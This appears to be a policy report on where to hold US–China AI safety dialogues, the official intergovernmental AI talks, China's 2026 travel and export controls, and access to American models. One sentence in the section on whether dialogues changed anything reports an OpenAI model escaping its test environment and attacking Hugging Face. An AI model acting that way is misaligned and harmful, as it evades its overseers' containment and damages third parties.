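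Foreigners who were in Shanghai disagreed about how much interest there is in severe risks. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese companies mostly treat safety as a legal duty and barely prioritize loss of control. He thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far, while joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons has a better chance. Triolo saw a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025 and called Xi's comments on safety groundbreaking.

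Both could be right, because Graylin was largely discussing companies and regulators, while Triolo was more interested in research institutes. An organizer who invites only professors will probably get too optimistic a picture of what Chinese developers are doing.

### What Singapore offers that Shanghai does not

Shanghai is better than Singapore for reaching Chinese officials and the engineers who build Chinese models. But China also uses Shanghai's World AI Conference for diplomacy. The day before the 2026 conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. According to Graylin and colleagues, no major Western democracy signed. Scientists can ignore the politics, but American officials and employees of American AI companies have to consider how attending will look in Washington.

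At meetings in Singapore, neither Beijing nor Washington controls the invitations or the final text. This seems to matter to Chinese experts. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined on its own. Officials from Singapore's IMDA helped write and organize the 2026 consensus, so Chinese and American participants could each defend it at home by saying it was not the other country's document.

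Singapore also attracts governments that have a stake in AI safety but are not part of the rivalry. The 2026 list includes staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU AI Office and India's technology ministry. Some of them might well go to Shanghai, but in Singapore they can work with Chinese experts without first deciding what to think of China's new organization.

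These arguments apply to third countries in general. Venice and Oxford, for example, are neutral enough for a private dialogue between scientists. Singapore's advantage over them is its combination of proximity to China, Mandarin speakers, a government that pays attention to AI safety, and offices of both American and Chinese companies.

### Hong Kong as a venue

Most Westerners can visit Hong Kong without a visa, and it borders Shenzhen. Graylin and colleagues describe it as China's financial bridge to global capital and think it is trying to become a place where Eastern and Western AI standards meet. Their main example is a document-processing assistant that more than 70 government departments had tried by April 2025. The assistant shows that the Hong Kong government uses locally built AI, but it is weak evidence that the city can bring rival countries together.

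Hong Kong is hard to use as a neutral venue. A Chinese participant may find it more comfortable than San Francisco, but an American official would still be meeting on Chinese territory. An organizer registered in the city would also have to steer the discussion away from sanctions and chip controls, which the national security laws make risky to discuss. Hong Kong has AI safety researchers, but neither of the Singapore documents lists anyone from a Hong Kong university. That may just reflect who the organizers knew.

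Hong Kong would be a better choice for a meeting about finance, because Chinese AI companies are listing or preparing to list there. An organizer could bring them together with international investors to discuss what a company should disclose about severe risks. The University of Hong Kong's AI governance hub would be a good host.

### The official US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in May 2024, and later that year the two countries agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The 2025 Singapore conference and the Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues took place during that gap.

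After Donald Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months.

The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI was part of the September trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

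Beijing accepted the general idea within days. After Xi's Washington visit, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments would create a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of the dialogue would be in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

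The results of the November meeting are less clear. A week before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue there would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)).

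Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No report of a separate November session of the AI dialogue could be found, so it is unclear whether officials have started comparing testing methods. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

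### Does an official dialogue make unofficial hosts less useful?

Unofficial hosts are less useful as messengers when governments have an official channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, doesn't need a nonprofit in Singapore to pass a message to Beijing. The US and Chinese governments also don't seem to need a neutral country, since they have met in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. China and Britain held their first intergovernmental AI dialogue in Beijing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

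Experts can still help with the technical work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support alone produces "a channel rather than a process", and argues that both governments also need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-up. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends pairing senior officials with real technical experts, partly because of problems at the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

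An alert channel requires a lot of technical work because the two governments have to decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before someone makes a call, and what the caller may reveal about a private company's model. Researchers could meet in Singapore to work through hypothetical incidents and give both governments a list of points on which they disagreed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed a similar approach, including joint or parallel scenario exercises and talks on common terms.

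Unofficial meetings can cover subjects that officials leave out. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls and open-source policy off the official agenda so that the talks stay narrow, which may be wise. However, the safety of open-weight models is one of the main subjects of the 2026 Singapore document. Scientists can study how to make those models harder to misuse while their governments avoid arguing about whether to restrict them.

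The official talks may not last either. They are part of a trade process that could break down over tariffs, and the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If the dialogue stops again, as it did after 2024, people who have kept meeting in Singapore will still have contacts they can reach.

The official dialogue probably makes a group that can host good technical meetings more useful, and a general "bridge" between the United States and China less useful. However, the US Treasury leads the American side and China's commerce ministry handles the announcements, so a group whose contacts are mostly computer scientists may have good ideas about incident alerts but no way to get them to the right office.

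### Has any dialogue changed anything?

Meetings and statements are easy to count, but they are only evidence that people met and agreed on a text. To show that a dialogue had an effect, an organizer needs evidence that someone acted differently afterwards and would not have done so anyway.

The incident channel is a useful test case, and someone who organizes dialogues could present it as a success. Xiao proposed a communication mechanism for AI incidents on 12 May 2026. The Singapore document that followed the May exchange recommended shared incident reporting, and speakers at a session in Shanghai in July discussed a common way to classify incidents. Bessent made his proposal in September, and the governments agreed on a channel within a week.

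There are other good explanations. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which would have made any official think about alerts. The idea is also old. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for naval incidents in 1972. A shared general idea is therefore weak evidence of influence. The evidence would be much stronger if the official agreement used an unusual detail from an expert paper, such as a particular severity scale, or if a negotiator said where the idea came from.

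Officials sometimes give other explanations. A participant in the Biden administration's efforts told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first had no interest in putting AI on the leaders' agenda. In this account, China changed its mind after it saw that the world was looking to the two powers for leadership and that talking had little downside. Experts may have helped Chinese officials reach that view, but the account doesn't depend on it.

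The Singapore Consensus had the more modest goal of getting more and better safety research done. The evidence so far is disappointing. Bengio and colleagues wrote a year later that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. They also said that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A better list of research topics can do little to strengthen those incentives.

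Scores from model tests would be a better measure than statements. Concordia's platform tests leading models for severe risks, and in May 2026 Concordia reported that protection against misuse was improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. This is not encouraging, since the 2025 consensus had made loss of control a research priority, though a year is a short time for research to reach products. Now that Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei have taken part, their models could be compared with those of Chinese companies that stayed away to see which improve faster. Any difference may arise because the companies that accept invitations already cared more about safety.

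Some benefits would never appear in such data. Two scientists who met in Singapore might trust each other enough to speak frankly during a crisis, and nobody else might ever hear about their conversation. That is a fair reason to fund some dialogues without proof of results, but it shouldn't excuse every meeting that leads nowhere. Before a closed meeting, organizers could write down what they hope will change and who would have to change it, then give the list to their funder to check a year later.

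## What an offshore base cannot do

In 2026 Beijing tightened its controls on foreign travel by AI researchers and on transfers of AI technology. An office in Singapore or Hong Kong does not exempt a group's mainland colleagues from these controls. Nearly all the evidence about how officials use them comes from commercial companies, so it is only suggestive for a small nonprofit, which owns little that a government would want to keep in the country.

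### Colleagues and families on the mainland

Opening a Singapore office doesn't change the legal position of a group's staff in Beijing. If Concordia AI's Singapore office published something that angered a Chinese ministry, officials could do little to that office, but they could call in the Beijing staff. There is no public sign that this has happened.

Concordia's offshore office may also come under mainland rules. If it is a subsidiary of Concordia's Beijing company, the money used to set it up was an outbound investment, which mainland authorities regulate. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, according to 每经网's *《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》9月15日起施行* (2026).

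Chinese citizens can face penalties at home for what they do abroad. The State Council's exit and entry rules, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), in force since 15 September, cover citizens who commit illegal acts abroad that harm national security or interests. After they return, officials can bar them from leaving again for six months to three years. A central ministry can impose the ban, and so can the government of the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has checked the facts. Officials normally have to give written reasons and explain how to appeal. They don't have to tell the person if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might first hear of a ban at the airport.

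Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the activities these rules cover "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He said outsiders would learn how Beijing uses the rules only once there were cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). No case involving an AI safety researcher could be found.

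Registering a nonprofit in Singapore does not remove the risk that Beijing will treat its Chinese employees' work as illegal. For example, a Chinese citizen who works there might brief British officials on security flaws in Chinese models. The briefing may be legal in both Singapore and Britain, but it is hard to predict whether Beijing would see it as an illegal act against the national interest. An employee with elderly parents in Wuhan may decide not to give the briefing because of that risk.

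Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), this is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone whose travel is restricted. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, who said officials planned to add more people over time. The people affected so far are founders and executives of companies that Beijing considers strategic. The authorities are probably less interested in a nonprofit's staff, but they might be as interested in the engineers it hopes to invite.

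### Getting permission to travel

Bloomberg had reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad. According to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), China already had such limits for key university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. The change extended them to the private companies that build many of China's best models.

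Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the data company Bright Data, told Fortune that researchers at some of his Chinese customers could not leave the country without telling the government, which made a Singapore office with local employees "a necessity for them to do business" (Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). Such an office works well for a company that needs people to meet its customers. It is much less useful to an AI safety group that wants to hear from the engineer who trained a particular model, because a local hire can't answer for the engineer.

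Under the September exit rules, the commerce ministry and other central departments can also impose exit bans on citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The rules set no maximum length for this kind of ban. Moving a meeting to Hong Kong doesn't avoid the ban, because China's 2012 exit and entry law treats a trip from the mainland to Hong Kong as an exit.

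Whoever issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and Chinese immigration officials can ask the traveller for supporting documents and electronic data. An organization that issues a false letter can be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. China would have trouble collecting the fine from a Singapore nonprofit, but officials could still turn the guest back at the border. Organizers would therefore be unwise to describe a workshop on loss of control as a general "innovation forum" in the hope of easier approval.

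These controls have not stopped Chinese companies from taking part in unofficial meetings. The document from Singapore's May 2026 safety exchange lists people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and Bloomberg reported the limits on Alibaba that same month. They may have obtained approval or been too junior to need it, and some may have contributed in writing. But the exchange took place before the exit rules took effect and before the reported extension to families, so it is poor evidence of whether Chinese companies will take part in the next one.

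An organizer can invite people early, accept substitutes and let guests join online. If the most important guests still can't travel, the meeting will have to be in Beijing or Shanghai, and an overseas nonprofit would then have to comply with the Overseas NGO Law.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, which makes AI agents, is the best-known test of whether a Chinese-founded company can leave the mainland. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, raised US$75 million in 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then moved its headquarters to Singapore and re-incorporated there. Meta bought the business that December for more than US$2 billion.

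Chinese authorities began an investigation soon after the companies announced the deal. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo it, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta had said that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", but at the start of June it cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

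On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Manus as saying that it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". Some users stood to lose data they had created while Meta owned the company.

Reports differ on how much of Manus was still in China. China Money Network says the company had closed its Chinese offices and laid off employees. Ang says it had a "continued footprint" there, which was enough for Beijing to claim jurisdiction. If Ang is right, a company might reduce its exposure by cutting its remaining ties to the mainland. If the offices had closed, even a fairly complete departure didn't stop Beijing from claiming jurisdiction. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer at Rödl, leaned towards the second reading when he told the broadcaster CNA that regulators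 had looked through the Singapore structure "to the technology's Chinese origin".

The order is weak evidence of how officials would treat nonprofits. Beijing objected to an American company buying valuable technology, while a project like AI Governance Exchange had little more than a newsletter. A closer parallel would be a Beijing team that builds a good system for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, then transfers it to a Singapore nonprofit with American donors. Officials might well question that transfer, even if nobody made money from it.

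Singapore did not publicly defend Manus, a company registered there, when China blocked its deal with Meta, which matters to any group considering registering in Singapore. Chee Hong Tat, Singapore's national development minister, said in July that China's intervention had not broken local law. He added that a technology company's home government decides whether it may move to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

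### People, data and model weights under the 2026 export controls

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

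One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect at once and applies until the final catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let an overseas party become its owner or controller. The last case would cover a deal like Meta's if Manus still had listed technology on the mainland. Exporters must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. They must also judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

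The commerce ministry's spokesperson (2026) explained how the final controls would treat different ways of taking a model abroad. For a Singapore nonprofit that wants to test a Chinese model, the explanation works out roughly as follows:

| What the nonprofit does | Treatment under the proposed controls |
|---|---|
| Sends prompts to the model over the internet, through the developer's app or programming interface (API) | Not a technology export, even if the model is on the restricted list |
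| Downloads model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| Runs unpublished weights on its own server in Singapore | An export if the model is restricted; the developer would need a licence |
| Does joint research with the developer outside the mainland | Automatic licence for restricted technology |
| Receives a tool that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited |

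The controls are milder than the headlines suggested. The spokesperson said most AI technologies could still be exported freely, and that automatic licences should be approved almost instantly. Developers who publish a restricted model's weights would also get an automatic licence, as would companies that take part in international standards work. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a report by a social media account linked to state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Large companies with compliance departments can evidently register quickly, but a university laboratory may take longer.

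Tests of a model's hacking ability are the most likely to conflict with the draft, which prohibits exports of AI-driven malware generation and restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry reasons that criminals or other non-state groups could misuse such technology, and that AI must remain under human control. Many AI safety researchers would agree. But a team that checks whether a model can write malware needs prompts, tools and sample results that may fall under the ban. An offshore nonprofit can't solve this by hosting the work.

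Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers cover staff travel. A conversation at a workshop in Singapore is not on the list of events that exporters must register, although the ministry can add to that list by notice. Under the exit rules, however, a researcher who breaks the technology-export rules can lose the right to leave the country. The announcement and the answers also contain no general rule for datasets, which come under China's separate data laws.

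### Who owns the group matters to American AI companies

In September 2025, Anthropic barred organizations controlled by companies in unsupported regions, such as China, from using its Claude models, wherever those organizations operate. The ban includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. If Concordia's Singapore office is a subsidiary of its Beijing company, being based in Singapore would not give it access to Claude.

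A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, so the 50 percent test doesn't fit it very well. But Anthropic's wording is about control, so a Singapore nonprofit with a board mostly of directors from a Beijing company might have to explain who runs it. An independent nonprofit with Singaporean and British directors shouldn't have this problem, even if all its work concerned China.

The choice of city matters more for groups without a mainland owner. When Anthropic announced the change, it and OpenAI both supported access to their models in Singapore but not in Hong Kong. A volunteer who wanted to teach a class on testing ChatGPT would therefore have had supported access in Singapore but not in Hong Kong. Companies revise their lists of supported locations, and access through another provider can follow different terms, so a group should check both before planning an experiment.

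An offshore base also does not exempt an organization from American government rules based on corporate control or nationality. The US Commerce Department's October 2023 chip rules required a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even when the chips were going to a third country. In June 2026, Ang reported that the US government had barred non-US individuals from using Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. Under that restriction, a Singaporean employee of an American nonprofit could have lost access while an American colleague in the same office kept it. It is unclear whether the restriction is still in force.

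A group that can't use the leading American models can still study open-weight models on its own computers. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones but are good enough for training students and developing many test methods. The lag is a serious handicap for anyone trying to find out what the most capable systems can do.

### What a Beijing office can reach

None of the groups based only offshore has published evidence of a mainland role comparable to Concordia AI's work on national standards and its joint risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

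Being in Beijing makes this work easier partly because much of it happens before anything is public. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials had consulted research institutions, industry bodies and major companies about the export controls before releasing the draft. After that, anyone could comment by email, fax or post, and nothing in the announcement limited this to people on the mainland. A Singapore nonprofit could have sent in an argument for exempting safety tests, but only after other people had already negotiated the text.

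It is not known whether officials consulted Concordia on the export controls. An office in Beijing doesn't guarantee an invitation, and Concordia has spent years building its contacts. A new Beijing company without those contacts might learn of the draft when everyone else does.

The Safe AI Forum has held dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai without a known mainland office. It is the best example of how an offshore group can reach senior people if it has prestige, good local hosts and staff who already know the field. But these dialogues don't provide the same kind of access as a seat on a standards committee, where members argue for months over the wording of a test.

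Chinese organizations have better access, but Sun, one of the founders of AI Governance Exchange, argued that they have to avoid some projects that are too sensitive. Concordia has criticized Chinese developers by name, but outsiders can't see which subjects it avoids. A Singapore group has more freedom to publish an unwelcome finding, though it may be less likely to have one because it has fewer conversations with the people who know where the problems are.

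Two groups could divide the work, with one in Beijing talking to companies and ministries and the other in Singapore publishing whatever is too awkward for the first to publish. This could work if they are really separate, but if they share staff, a name or a donor, Beijing officials may hold the mainland group responsible for both because it is the one they can reach. The Singapore group should at least warn its mainland partner before publishing anything sensitive, and be prepared for the partner to object.

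### Pressure on Singapore's neutrality

Singapore's officials present the country as open to both China and the United States. Chee said the government respects both countries' national security concerns and concentrates on offering companies a stable base instead of asking where they come from. This position is consistent but modest, because the government is promising fair treatment within Singapore, not protection from either Beijing or Washington.

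Companies had hoped for more from a move to Singapore. Kerry Goh, chief executive of the investment firm Kamet Capital, said such a move gives international clients "comfort" that local rules govern a company's data and intellectual property, according to Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry*. What happened to Manus gives clients of a Chinese-founded company good reason to question how far they can rely on those rules. Wiendieck expects any Chinese-founded company to face intense scrutiny if it tries to sell itself to an American buyer.

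Chong also sees a risk from the other direction. According to Milli Chronicle, he thinks Singapore could come to look like a grey zone for technology transfers and provoke a reaction from regulators. An AI safety group could attract this suspicion without selling anything. If it rented advanced chips in Singapore and invited engineers from Beijing to help design experiments, an official in Washington might think the group was giving Chinese engineers access to restricted hardware, even though its staff would consider the work joint safety research.

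The pressure may also matter less for nonprofits than for companies. China's measures so far concern valuable technology and the people who build it, and its draft controls make joint research easier. Beijing also says it wants international cooperation on the risk of losing control of AI. The United States has begun an AI dialogue with China, which makes it harder for American officials to object to scientists discussing the same risks in Singapore.

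Attendance would be a better guide than official statements to whether the pressure is driving Chinese experts away. Mainland participation in Singapore's safety exchange grew between 2025 and 2026, so it had not yet done so by May 2026. If Singapore holds another exchange in 2027, a useful check will be whether Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei still attend, and whether they send engineers who work on their models or only policy staff.
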